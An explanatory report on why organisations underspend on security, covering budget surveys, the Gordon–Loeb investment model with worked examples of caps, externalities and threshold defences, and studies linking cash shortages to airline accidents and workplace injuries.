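# How budgets limit security spending in organisations that face severe risks

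## How security budgets are set and what can limit them

A security budget is the money and staff that an organisation assigns to preventing, detecting and recovering from theft, intrusion or sabotage. Most companies and hospitals now spend the bulk of it on protecting computers and data. Museums also spend it on guards, cameras and locks. Companies typically list security among their top five risks, yet most security chiefs received no budget increase in 2025, according to Steve Martano, a partner at the recruitment firm Artico Search, in IANS and Artico Search's *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025).

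Organisations sometimes underspend on security because they are short of money. A rich company may also underspend because it expects a better return from another project, a breach would mostly hurt its customers, or it cannot find engineers to do the work. The remedy depends on the cause. A grant helps a poor hospital, for example, but does little for a company that cannot hire.

### What the money buys

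IANS, a research and advisory firm for security executives, and Artico Search surveyed 587 chief information security officers between April and August 2025. These executives run their organisations' defences against intrusion, and most of those surveyed were in the United States. On average, they spent 39% of their budgets on staff, 29% on software and 12% on outsourced work. The remaining fifth went to projects, hardware, training and a small discretionary sum. Security operations, the daily work of watching networks for intruders and responding to them, was the largest item within both staff and software.

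Salaries and software subscriptions recur every year, so about two-thirds of the budget is committed before a security chief chooses anything new. In IANS's *Large Enterprise CISOs Face Budget and Expectations Disconnect* (2026), Martano warns that small price increases in software renewals can quickly erode a flat budget at a large company. If software takes 29% of a flat budget, a 10% rise in its price leaves other spending with almost 3% less of the total. Software's share is also growing. *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that it had reached 35% in 2026, based on IANS's next survey, of 500 US security executives.

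### The yearly round

Most organisations set their budgets once a year, starting some months before the new financial year. The chief financial officer gives each department a target. The security chief then submits a request, which usually starts from last year's sum, adds pay rises and contract increases, and lists new projects with a cost and a justification for each. Where security belongs to the IT department, the head of IT may trim the request before anyone in finance reads it. The chief financial officer then compares the request with those from other departments, including projects that would earn revenue, and the chief executive and the board approve a total.

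If sales fall short during the year, the finance chief may still freeze hiring or ask every department to return part of its budget. Salaries and signed contracts are hard to cut at short notice, so the savings tend to come from projects that have not begun, which in security are often improvements. IANS and Artico Search advise security chiefs to get executives to agree explicitly to each delay and the resulting risk. They also observe that funding is often easier to get for technology than for staff. Martano describes the result as teams that own a tool but lack the staff to use it fully.

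Attackers have little influence on how security budgets change from year to year. The Retail and Hospitality Information Sharing and Analysis Center (RH-ISAC), through which retailers, hotels and restaurants exchange warnings about threats, surveys its members' security chiefs about their budgets. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* reports that company growth, routine annual adjustments and new digital projects supported increases in the centre's 2026 benchmark, while cost control and economic pressure were the main reasons for cuts. IANS reached a similar view in its 2026 survey. Muncaster reports that it concluded two things matter most for budget growth: the company's ownership, which shapes how much it wants to spend on security, and its performance, which determines whether it can. Among venture-backed companies, 71% raised their security budgets,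 compared with 52% of publicly listed ones. Growth may explain part of that difference, since young companies tend to expand every department at once.

### Why security ranks low

Suppose a company can invest $2 million in either a new product line or a package of backups and login controls. The product line would earn $600,000 a year. The controls would cut the yearly chance of a $50 million breach from 4% to 2%. The expected loss, which is the probability of a breach multiplied by the damage it would do, would fall from $2 million a year to $1 million. On these invented numbers, the controls are worth $1 million a year, which makes them the better investment.

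The controls may well lose to the product, because the product's earnings will appear in the accounts every quarter and the saving from the controls never will. Over five years the company has an 82% chance of suffering no breach without the controls and a 90% chance with them, so it will probably see no breach whichever it chooses. The finance chief cannot check the estimate either, because a century of the company's own records would contain about four breaches without the controls and two with them, which is too few to tell the rates apart. An executive who rejects the controls will probably have changed jobs before anyone can tell whether the decision was a mistake.

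The security chief, who would answer for a breach, also seldom controls the budget. The person who does is often judged on launching things quickly. Members of RH-ISAC named tension between security and IT priorities as their most common difficulty, ahead of budget limits. The spread of AI inside companies is a recent example. Gary Brickhouse, security chief at GuidePoint Security, said in *Bigger AI Security Budgets Should Be Coming In 2027* (Alspach, 2026) that some executives first want to know what return the new AI tools will bring, and that many security teams meanwhile concentrate their existing budgets on preventing the most catastrophic outcomes. GuidePoint sells security services, so Brickhouse has an interest in larger budgets, but the sequence he describes is what the ranking process would produce.

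The finance chief has reason to be sceptical, however. If nobody can verify the benefit of a security measure, a security chief could use the same argument to justify almost any sum. Vendors encourage this. *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) quotes IANS researchers who complain that vendors are "racing to monetize the AI hype" by adding features to their products.

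### What other organisations spend

With no agreed measure of risk, both sides of the negotiation look to what similar organisations spend. The usual benchmarks are security spending as a share of revenue, as a share of the IT budget, and as growth over the previous year. IANS and Artico Search note that security chiefs often cite such ratios in discussions with finance chiefs and boards.

In their 2025 survey, the average security budget was 0.69% of revenue, the same as in 2024, and 10.9% of IT spending, down from 11.9%. Budgets grew by 4%, half the previous year's rate and the lowest in five years. In the RH-ISAC benchmark, security budgets were 0.75% of revenue in 2025, up from 0.57%, and 5.8% of the IT budget. Growth was only slightly higher at large companies. IANS surveyed 355 security chiefs at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue and found that their budgets grew by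 an average of 5% in 2025, down from 8%. IT budgets at those companies grew faster than security budgets, and AI and other infrastructure took a disproportionate share of the new money.

These figures are less precise than their decimal places suggest. RH-ISAC's members reported IT spending of 3.9% of revenue. Security at 0.75% of revenue would then be about 19% of IT spending, but the same benchmark gives 5.8%. Perhaps different members answered different questions, or a few unusual companies skewed the averages. Estimates of growth also differ. The consultancy BCG surveyed about 300 security leaders around the world and put the increase in 2025 at 12%, three times the figure from IANS and Artico Search. All of these numbers come from volunteers describing their own budgets, and companies differ in what they count as security.

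Budget growth also varies widely between organisations. IANS's 2026 survey found mean growth of 5%, as Jones reports, but Muncaster gives the median as zero, with 55% of respondents holding their budgets flat or cutting them. The mean is higher because a minority had large increases. Larger companies had larger budgets. Jones reports a range from about $1 million at companies with revenue of $100 million or less to more than $30 million at those with revenue above $10 billion. That is about 1% of revenue for a company with revenue of $100 million and roughly 0.3% for one with revenue of $10 billion.

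Even an accurate average shows only what companies usually spend, which may not be what they need to spend. Suppose two companies each have revenue of $1 billion, but one sells garden furniture and the other stores the medical records of ten million people. At 0.69% of revenue, both would spend $6.9 million on security, though a breach would do far more damage at the second. Economists who calculate an optimal level of spending start from the probability of a breach and the damage it would cause, and the ratio includes neither. Using the average as a guide is also circular, because if every company copies an average that is too low, they will all look prudent while spending too little. A ratio can also fall while protection improves. Security's share of IT spending fell in 2025 even though security budgets grew, because IT budgets grew faster.

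The security chiefs do not think the average is enough. In the 2025 survey, 11% called their organisation adequately staffed, and 53% said it was somewhat or significantly understaffed. In ISG's *2026 Cybersecurity Study* (2026), 58% of respondents judged their budgets insufficient for AI-related risks. Department heads rarely say their budgets are too large, so these answers are weak evidence of the size of the shortfall.

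### Five limits on spending

Several obstacles can each keep a budget flat. The table defines each one, with an invented example and the kind of evidence that would suggest it is present.

| Limit | Meaning | Invented example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash limit | The organisation cannot pay for a measure even though it judges the measure worth its cost. | A clinic with nine days of cash in the bank postpones a backup system that its director wants. | Low reserves, lenders who refuse credit, cuts to essential work in every department |
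| Margin target | Managers cap costs to reach a chosen operating margin, the share of revenue left after the costs of running the business. | A retailer aiming for a 10% margin rejects a monitoring contract that would leave it with 9.8%. | Healthy profits alongside hiring freezes, especially shortly before the company reports its results |
| Opportunity cost | The same money, staff or time would have earned something in its best other use. | A software company puts ten engineers on a new product and leaves its old login system alone. | Plans or minutes in which a named project took the money or the people |
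| Externality | Harm from a breach falls on people other than the organisation that was breached. | A payroll firm leaves records unencrypted because thieves would rob its clients' employees. | Small losses for the firm and large ones for others after a breach; higher spending once a law or contract makes the firm pay |
| Capacity limit | Skilled people, equipment or time are short, and more money cannot quickly remove the shortage. | A bank approves twenty security posts and has filled six by December. | Vacancies at competitive salaries, unspent budget, software that nobody has time to run |

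One way to distinguish these cases is to ask what each organisation would do with an extra million dollars that it could spend on anything. The clinic would buy its backup system. The retailer would report a higher profit, and the software company would hire more people for its product. The payroll firm could already afford encryption and would still see no reason to pay for it. The bank would want to spend the money on security but could not do so this year.

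Real cases are harder to classify, and the people involved have reasons to misdescribe them. After a breach, it is more comfortable to say "we could not afford it" than "we preferred something else", so an organisation's accounts are better evidence than its statements. A cash limit and a margin target look the same to a security chief, because finance refuses the request in both cases. Vacancies are also ambiguous. The security chiefs in the 2025 survey blamed their shortages on both hiring difficulties and budget constraints, but when a post stays empty at a low salary, that is better evidence of a salary problem than of a shortage of engineers. Small teams reported the worst shortages, with 72% of those with fewer than ten people understaffed, against 19% of those with a hundred or more. The gap would probably be smaller if a general scarcity of skilled people were the whole explanation.

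### The rush to spend in autumn 2026

Priorities can also change within weeks. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that finds flaws in software, and at first gave access only to approved partners. Lee Klarich, chief product and technology officer of the security company Palo Alto Networks, said that people reported about 1,500 new flaws in open-source software worldwide in May, and that a month later roughly a dozen companies had found more than 37,000 with Mythos alone. The comparison exaggerates the danger, because the second figure includes minor and unconfirmed flaws and Klarich's company sells products to deal with them. It does show how much checking security teams had to do.

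Evidence on company security budgets was still mixed in September. The IANS survey published that month showed median growth of zero, while The Information's *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets* described large companies raising planned spending on AI models that detect flaws and on systems that monitor how employees use AI. In October, news broke of critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. The Information's *‘Nobody’s Ready’* reports that Vijay Rayapati, head of the software startup Atomicwork, told about 30 engineers to drop everything and put security first.

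Larger organisations were already spending more on security. *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the bank added 1,000 outside contractors to 3,000 existing staff to work through flaws that Mythos and other models had found. The bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, spoke of hundreds of millions of dollars in a single quarter, but that sum also covers work on money-laundering controls after a fine, so it does not show what the software repairs cost. *企业修漏洞速度赶不上AI找漏洞，银行、能源巨头掀起网络安全支出潮* (董), a Chinese-language account of The Information's reporting, describes a large American energy supplier whose security budget of about $30 million had risen by more than 10% in a year. The supplier had begun drawing on next year's budget to pay for extra AI features. Managers at Goldman Sachs were discussing whether AI spending on security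 might soon overtake AI spending on programming tools, which was then the bank's largest AI expense.

These companies found money outside the annual budget round once the threat had become visible, which suggests that a lack of cash had not held them back. But these are only a few examples, mostly of large companies. Wider surveys measure what companies intend to spend. *The New Security Agenda* (Zhang and Colby, 2026) found that 87% of 100 security chiefs at companies with more than 1,000 employees expected spending to rise. Zhang and Colby write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in security companies. Some buyers were already economising. The software company UiPath had cut its spending on Mythos and similar commercial models by switching to cheaper open ones.

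Organisations with money for repairs also could not immediately get the people to do them. When the PHP flaws appeared, along with others in a widely used open-source library, the IT services company Diversified had to use most of its roughly 100 IT staff to find exposed systems and install patches, including analysts and engineers who do not normally work on security. Its chief information officer, Viral Tripathi, said the repairs took a great deal of time from ordinary operations. According to 董, Diversified planned to hire at least three full-time security workers and raise its security software budget by about 20% the following year.

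## How much an organisation should spend, and what a spending cap changes

To judge whether an organisation underspends on security, we need to know how much it should spend. Most economists who try to calculate that amount start from the model in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002). The model treats security like any other purchase, which is worth making until the next dollar spent saves less than a dollar. The same calculation gives the cost of a spending cap.

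### The Gordon–Loeb model

The model describes a firm that has one thing to protect, such as a customer list, and must decide how much more to spend on protecting it. Its vulnerability, v, is the probability that an attack would succeed if the firm spent nothing more on security. L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that an attack occurs. Without further spending, the firm's expected loss is therefore vL.

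The firm can spend an amount z to lower the probability of a breach. The breach function, S(z, v), gives the probability that remains. Spending z cuts the expected loss from vL to S(z, v)L, so the firm chooses z to maximise

(v − S(z, v))L − z.

Gordon and Loeb assume that every extra dollar lowers the probability, but by less than the dollar before it, and that no sum lowers it to zero. The best level of spending, z*, then satisfies

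−S_z(z*, v) × L = 1,

where S_z is the change in the breach probability per extra dollar. In words, the last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. If even the first dollar would save less than that, the firm should spend nothing.

The firm is risk-neutral, so it would be indifferent between losing $1 million for certain and a 1% chance of losing $100 million. The variable z is spending on top of existing protection, not the whole security budget, so it cannot be compared with the spending ratios that security chiefs quote to their boards.

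### A worked example, with and without a cap

A simple breach function is S = v/(αz + 1), where S is the probability that an attack succeeds when the organisation spends z dollars on security, v is that probability with no spending, and α measures how much protection a dollar buys. If α is 0.00001 per dollar, spending $100,000 halves the probability of a breach and spending $900,000 cuts it to a tenth. A firm that is certain to face an attack, with v = 0.6 and a potential loss L of $100 million, has an expected loss of $60 million if it spends nothing.

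The next dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by αvL/(αz + 1)², which here is 600/(αz + 1)². The first dollar saves $600. The firm should spend until the next dollar saves only one dollar, which happens when αz + 1 = √600, or about 24.5. It should therefore spend about $2.35 million. This lowers the probability of a breach from 60% to 2.4% and the expected loss to $2.45 million. Spending and expected loss together come to $4.8 million.

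If the finance chief caps spending at $1 million, the probability of a breach is 5.5% and the expected loss is about $5.45 million. Another dollar of spending would reduce the expected loss by 600/11², or about $4.96, which economists call the shadow price of the cap. After subtracting the dollar itself, the firm forgoes $3.96, so it would gain by borrowing at any interest rate below 396%. In total, the cap costs the firm about $1.66 million, because spending plus expected loss comes to $6.45 million with the cap and $4.8 million without it.

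The price also works as a cut-off. A firm with no cap buys every measure that saves more than a dollar for each dollar spent. A firm capped at $1 million has to turn down measures that would save two or three dollars for each dollar spent, because it has better uses for the money. The price falls quickly as the cap rises. At a cap of $2 million, the next dollar would save only $1.36.

Opportunity cost is unlikely to explain a very low security budget. If the firm's best other project returns $1.30 for each dollar, the firm should fund security until the next dollar saves only $1.30, which happens at about $2.05 million. That is only $300,000 less than it should spend without the other project. A security budget of $1 million would be justified only if the other project returned $4.96 per dollar, and few projects do. A firm that stops at $1 million has probably run short of cash, or its managers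 do not believe the estimates.

### The 37% rule

The best level of spending in the example is about 4% of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved that the best level never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%, for two families of breach function. The first family is v/(αz + 1)^β, with β at least 1, and the second is v^(αz + 1). The example uses the first family with β = 1, for which the maximum is 25%. This maximum rises towards 37% as β grows.

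Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, extended the result to every breach function that is log-convex. This means that each dollar removes no larger a proportion of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. His proof is short. Let R be the expected loss that remains at the optimum. The last dollar saves one dollar, so it removes a proportion 1/R of what is left. Every earlier dollar removed at least that proportion, so the original expected loss, vL, must have been at least R × e^(z*/R). Rearranging gives

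z*/vL ≤ (z*/R) × e^(−z*/R).

The right-hand side has the form x × e^(−x), which reaches its maximum of 1/e (about 0.37) when x = 1. At that maximum, a firm with an expected loss of $100 spends $37 and still expects to lose $37.

Lelarge also gives a reason to expect log-convexity. If a firm's protections work independently and an attacker has to get past each one, each protection multiplies the probability of a breach by some fraction. If the firm buys the best-value protections first, the same amount of money spent later reduces that probability by a smaller proportion. The argument assumes that the firm can buy part of a protection.

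The rule sets a maximum, and many firms should spend far less, some of them nothing even though they are very exposed. In the second family, protecting something that is already almost certain to leak costs more than it saves. Gordon and Loeb give a case with L = $400,000 in which spending pays only if v lies between about 0.1 and 0.7. They also mention a company trying to sell one of its businesses, where so many people may know of the plan that watching them all would cost more than the secret is worth.

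*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) applies the model to an imaginary appliance manufacturer with twenty sets of data, each worth between $20 million and $100 million. The firm adds $1 million at a time to the budget for each set and stops when the next million would save less than $1 million. A $100 million set with a 60% chance of a breach gets $4 million. A $100 million set with an 80% chance gets only $3 million, because the example assumes that the first few million dollars are especially effective for that set. The right budget can therefore be smaller for a more vulnerable system.

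### When the damage is larger than the firm

Suppose a breach would do $100 billion of damage, but the firm is worth $1 billion. Under limited liability, its owners can lose no more than they put in, so they plan for a loss of $1 billion. With the same v and α as before, the firm spends about $7.6 million. If it planned for the full $100 billion, it would spend about $77 million.

The owners have calculated correctly that spending an extra $70 million on security would lose them money, because it would reduce their own expected loss by only $7 million. It would reduce the total expected loss by almost $700 million, but 99% of that benefit would go to other people. More cash would not change the decision, since the firm could already afford the $70 million and chose to keep it.

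A spending cap creates a different gap, and one firm can have both gaps. The table compares the cases, all with v = 0.6 and α = 0.00001.

| Damage from a breach | Who decides | Spending | Probability of a breach | Expected harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Firm with no cap | $2.35 million | 2.4% | $2.4 million |
| $100 million | Firm with a $1 million cap | $1 million | 5.5% | $5.5 million |
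| $100 billion | Firm worth $1 billion, with a $1 million cap | $1 million | 5.5% | $5.5 billion |
| $100 billion | Firm worth $1 billion, with no cap | $7.6 million | 0.77% | $775 million |
| $100 billion | Society | $77 million | 0.077% | $77 million |

Lifting the cap on the $1 billion firm closes less than a tenth of the gap between $1 million and $77 million in security spending. Yet it removes 87% of the avoidable harm, because the first dollars spent reduce harm the most. Such a firm would put a grant towards security until its spending reached $7.6 million. Beyond that, the owners would rather use the firm's money for something else, and only a legal requirement or a grant tied to security would get them to spend more on it.

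Gordon and Loeb restrict their model to losses below some very large sum, which excludes disasters, because people facing ruin are rarely risk-neutral. Risk aversion would raise the best level of spending, so $77 million probably underestimates what society would want spent.

An externality has the same effect on the calculation as limited liability, because the firm leaves the harm to other people out of L. If the law does not charge a firm for the harm to its customers, a stricter law can make it pay. This remedy does not work when the damage exceeds everything the firm owns, because the owners will still plan for a loss of $1 billion however much a court can award.

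Harm to outsiders can matter even when it is not enormous. *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2015 extension of the model, by Gordon, Loeb and two co-authors, that applies the 37% ceiling to the harm to everyone. If outsiders lose 1.72 times as much as the firm, the total is 2.72 times the firm's own loss, and 37% of that equals the firm's entire expected loss. Above this level, society may want the firm to spend more on security than the firm itself expects to lose, which no firm would do voluntarily.

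How often breaches pass that mark depends on the courts as well as on the damage. Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, used legal cases to estimate external harm and how much of it the law makes firms bear. According to Krutilla and colleagues, both that study and the 2015 paper suggest that harm on this scale is likely in practice. The US Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) describes private underinvestment as a rational response to externalities.

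### Defences that work only above a threshold

All the calculations so far assume that each dollar buys a little more safety, but many defences work only once they are complete. For example, a fence around three sides of a building does not keep intruders out.

A hypothetical chemical company has a secret formula. Losing it would cost $200 million, and a thief has a 60% chance of stealing it, so the expected loss is $120 million. The only effective defence is to move all work on the formula to a separate site with its own network, guards and staff. The move costs $50 million and cuts the thief's chance to 6%. Until the move is complete, copies remain on the old network, where the thief can still steal one, so spending $20 million on a partial move achieves nothing.

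A company with enough money should buy the defence, which costs $50 million and saves $108 million in expected losses. A company with a cap of $20 million should buy none of it, because spending the $20 million would leave the expected loss unchanged at $120 million. Its managers would be doing the best they could under the cap, though an outsider who saw a security budget of zero might conclude that they did not care about the formula.

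The price of the cap is misleading here. It appears to be zero because, with $20 million already spent, the next dollar saves nothing, yet raising the cap to $50 million would leave the company $58 million better off. Organisations therefore need to compare whole packages when they consider threshold defences. A $30 million grant would solve this company's problem, but a $10 million grant would be useless. The company could also save up over three years if most of the $50 million is a one-off cost, but this would not help if the site costs $50 million every year to run.

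Limited liability can lead owners to reject the same defence. If the chemical company were worth only $80 million, the move would save its owners at most $43 million, so they would refuse to pay $50 million for it even if a bank offered to lend them the money.

Products that cannot be bought in part cause a milder version of the problem. Lelarge identifies it as the knapsack problem from computer science, which is how to choose items of fixed size to fill a limited space. For example, an organisation might have a budget of $1 million and a choice of three products. One costs $600,000 and cuts the probability of a breach to 25% of its original level. The other two cost $500,000 each, and each cuts the probability to 40% of what it would otherwise be. The first is the best value per dollar, but it leaves $400,000, which is too little to buy either of the others. The other two together use the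 whole budget and cut the probability to 16% of its original level.

Gordon and Loeb knowingly left this out, arguing that firms can usually increase spending in small steps and that most already have some security to build on. They also note that a firm will not invest at all if the fixed cost of a defence is large enough. Their argument is reasonable for a firm adding staff or software licences to an existing team, but it does not apply to the chemical company.

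Other economists have changed the shape of the breach function. Hausken (2014), in *Returns to information security investment*, points out that the usual shape implies modest spending deters most attackers. He allows for a shape in which the first dollars do little and only substantial spending deters attackers. In the limiting case, the probability of a breach stays at its original level until spending reaches a threshold, then drops to zero.

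Such shapes also break the 37% rule. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson credits Hausken with the first counterexamples but notes that they depart considerably from the original assumptions. Willemson kept those assumptions and still found breach functions for which the best level of spending comes close to 50% of the expected loss. When he dropped one technical condition, about how smoothly the function must bend, the figure came close to 100%.

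His functions have the form v(1 − z/b)^k, where b is the sum that removes the risk completely. When k is almost 1, each dollar removes nearly the same amount of risk. If the expected loss is $10 million and $9 million removes all of it, every dollar saves about $1.11, so the firm should spend close to $9 million, or 90% of its expected loss. Lelarge's proof does not apply to these functions because each dollar removes a larger proportion of the remaining risk than the one before, until the last dollar removes all of it.

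*Investing in Cybersecurity*, which otherwise recommends the 37% rule, accepts that these counterexamples are correct. The realistic shape is an empirical question, as Farrow and Szanton concluded, and probably differs from one defence to another. A finance chief can reasonably use the rule to question a request for more of the same software, but it is a poor reason to reject a defence that works only when complete.

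### Attackers who respond, and defences that last

In the original model, attackers do not react to what the firm does. *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions* (Ebel and Mitra, 2023) adds an attacker who also compares costs with gains. The defender spends first. The attacker then decides how many attempts to make, and makes none if the chance of success is too low to justify the cost of an attempt. The paper calls the amount the defender must spend to deter all attempts the "Price of Deterrence".

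In one of Ebel and Mitra's examples, scaled to millions of dollars, a successful attack would cost the defender $10 million and gain the attacker $10 million. Each attempt costs the attacker $1 million and has a 75% chance of success before the defender spends anything. As the defender spends more, the attacker first tries harder to make up for the lower odds, with effort peaking when the defender has spent about $2.2 million, and then eases off, stopping at $6.9 million. Every dollar up to that point saves the defender more than $1.30, so the defender should spend the full $6.9 million. Under Gordon and Loeb's original formula, which assumes a single attack, the defender would spend about $1.7 million. In general, Ebel and Mitra find that the best level of spending is substantially higher than Gordon and Loeb's, and that it can jump when the initial vulnerability changes only slightly.

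The original model also covers a single period, as if the firm bought all its security again each year. Krutilla and colleagues treat security as an asset that wears out gradually. The firm should then add to it until one more dollar of security saves r + δ dollars a year, where r is the return the firm requires on its money and δ is the share of the asset that wears out each year. This sum is in effect 1 in the original model, but they think it is typically between 0.13 and 0.53. The 37% ceiling still applies to the yearly cost, but the ceiling on the asset's value becomes 37% divided by r + δ, which for those values is between 0.7 and 2.8 times a year's expected loss.

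In the worked example with r + δ = 0.3, their formula gives defences worth $4.4 million, which cost about $1.3 million a year to maintain and finance. That is cheaper than spending $2.35 million every year, and it cuts the yearly probability of a breach to 1.3%. A firm that is short of cash may be able to pay $1.3 million a year but not $4.4 million at the start, although leasing or borrowing would help. The calculation overstates the advantage of long-lived defences because it treats all security spending as buying a lasting asset, while the largest item in most security budgets is salaries.

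The timing of spending also matters because attacks tend to come in bursts, for example after someone discovers a new software flaw. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, model a firm that can raise its spending as soon as an attack makes further attacks more likely. In their simulations, this policy did significantly better than a fixed level of spending. A budget that managers set once a year therefore works less well, even when the yearly total is right, unless they can release money early, as some large companies did in autumn 2026.

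### Uncertain estimates

Nobody can observe v, L or S directly, and Gordon and Loeb admit that no simple procedure exists for estimating them. In the worked example, the firm can afford a moderate error. If it estimates the damage at $25 million when it would really be $100 million, it spends $1.1 million. Its spending and expected loss then total $6 million instead of $4.8 million, so the mistake costs about $1.2 million, slightly less than the extra cost of the $1 million spending cap.

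Rare disasters are harder to budget for because they can account for much of the average damage. Suppose 99% of breaches would cost $100 million and 1% would cost $10 billion. The average damage is $199 million, about half of which comes from the rare case. A firm worth $1 billion can lose no more than that, so it would count only $109 million. It would spend about $2.5 million, while someone who counted all the damage would spend $3.4 million. If the firm ignored the 1% case because it had never seen one, it would spend slightly less.

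Gordon, Loeb and their colleague Lei Zhou returned to these problems in 2026. *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026), a summary from their school, the University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business, lists eight obstacles to setting a budget, including extreme uncertainty about the probability of a breach, the difficulty of estimating catastrophic losses, and externalities. The researchers keep 37% of the expected loss as a general ceiling on spending and advise firms to update their estimates as new information arrives. Updating should work well for common attacks, which supply plenty of data, but it will help much less with a disaster that no firm has yet experienced.

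They argue that firms would invest closer to the level that is best for society if they included the costs to customers, partners and national security. But such a firm would be paying for other people's safety, and its competitors might not. The authors also support tying senior executives' pay to security results, as some firms have begun to do. This could help where a finance chief controls the money and a security chief takes the blame, but it would not make the owners count losses they will never have to pay.

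## Airlines and factories: what happens to safety when cash runs short

Gordon and Loeb's model implies that a firm with a tight cap on spending will turn down protection worth several times its price. This prediction is hard to test on security, because companies rarely publish their security budgets and may not notice when someone copies their data. Accidents are better recorded, because US law requires many employers to log injuries and an airline can hardly conceal a crash. Several economists have used those records to study whether companies protect people less when money is short.

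### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin the year before. The one-year gap matters because low profits in the same year could be a result of the accident. She also allowed for the year, the average length of flights, the airline's experience, and the extra risks of flying abroad or in Alaska.

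A profit margin 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher was associated with a 7.4% lower accident rate the next year. At the rates of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise because the average airline had only 1.3 accidents a year, including non-fatal ones. If profits had no effect, a link this strong would still appear by chance about 7% of the time.

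Good managers might keep both profits and safety high, so the two would rise and fall together even if money had no effect on safety. Rose therefore compared each airline with its own average over the period. The link became stronger and its estimate more precise, so lasting differences in management cannot explain it. Temporary bad management could still explain it, if it lowered profits first and caused accidents later.

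The link was strongest at the 15 smallest airlines, where each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 2–3% fewer accidents. The six largest, including American, Delta and United, showed no clear effect. Accidents are too rare to prove that small and large airlines differ, but the difference is clear in Rose's records of incidents, which are hazards that end without serious injury or damage. Each extra point of margin was associated with 4–8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines and slightly more at large ones.

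Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the US aviation regulator may watch them more closely. Only the first explanation involves a cash limit. She also could not separate the effect of a cash shortage from that of limited liability, which leaves the owners of a nearly bankrupt airline with little more to lose.

### What a windfall can show

Economists can separate the effect of money on safety from the effect of management by studying sudden gains or losses of cash that are unrelated to how well a firm runs its factories. For example, Congress might unexpectedly cut the tax on bringing foreign profits home, which would benefit a plant owner with profits abroad but not the owner of a similar plant without them. Management at both plants would be unchanged, so if injuries then fell only at the first owner's plant, the money would be the likely cause. Economists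 can also use a windfall to test whether a shortage of cash was limiting safety spending, because a firm that could already afford every worthwhile safety measure would have no reason to buy more.

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, used injury records from about 25,000 US workplaces belonging to 2,251 companies between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt rose by 22 percentage points as a share of its assets, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6% higher the following year, and injuries that led to at least a day off work were 6.5% higher. Injuries did not predict later debt, so they probably did not cause it. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but this link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time.

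They then studied three events that changed how much cash some companies had. The table gives the change in injuries relative to the average rate, calculated from their estimates.

| Event | Companies affected | Change in injuries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2004 law cut the tax on foreign profits brought home from 35% to 5.25%, for one time only | Those with foreign profits gained cash | About 2.4% lower | Multinationals may differ from the companies in the comparison group in ways the data do not record |
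| Lenders stopped refinancing many loans in 2007–08 | Those with large debts due in 2008 lost cash | About 3% higher | Injury rates in the two groups were already moving differently before the crisis |
| Oil prices rose and fell sharply in 2002–09 | Oil producers gained when prices rose; the study counts injuries only at their non-oil workplaces | About 2% lower for each doubling of the price | Only 150 workplaces at 19 companies |

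Cohn and Wardlaw scaled these results up to a cash gain or loss of about 15% of a company's assets, which gave changes of 8.4% to 11.9%. The 11.9% figure comes from the credit crisis, but the coefficient they quote in the text for that period implies a figure closer to 9%. The scaling also requires guesses about how much cash each company gained or lost.

Companies affected by one event were about as likely as other companies to be affected by the others, so a single hidden cause is unlikely to explain all three results. In the tax and oil cases, the effect was stronger at companies with more debt, as you would expect if cash were the constraint. But some of the results are statistically weak. When Cohn and Wardlaw compared workplaces only within the same industry, the effect of the tax cut was no longer statistically significant in one of their two types of model. The study is good evidence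 that cash affects safety, but much weaker evidence of the size of the effect.

Other research on debt mostly agrees. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplaces became more dangerous when a company broke the terms of a loan and its lenders pressed it to cut costs. Cohn and Wardlaw also describe a 1997 study by Dionne and colleagues that found some evidence that debt affected accidents, but only at airlines that owed more than they owned. Limited liability would explain that pattern at least as well as a shortage of cash would. Filer and Golbe (2003) instead found fewer safety violations at firms with more debt, but their sample was small and they did not compare each firm with itself over time.

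### When business is good

Higher sales bring in cash, but they also make each hour of production more valuable. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) separated these effects at US metal mines, using changes in world metal prices, which no single mine controls. When prices rose, injuries and violations of safety rules increased substantially. When an event brought a mine more cash without making its output more valuable, injuries fell.

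Both a cash limit and opportunity cost therefore mattered, and opportunity cost usually mattered more. In a model where security needs only money, another good project makes little difference to the best level of spending on security. A mine is different because safety and production need the same workers and machines. When metal is expensive, stopping a drill for repairs costs more, and having more cash does not provide a second crew. Software companies may face the same problem when the engineers who could repair an old login system are also building the next product.

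### Earnings targets

A company can also neglect safety when it has plenty of money. In 2005, when BP was earning billions of dollars a year, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. Cohn and Wardlaw report that the US Chemical Safety Board blamed the explosion partly on a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve.

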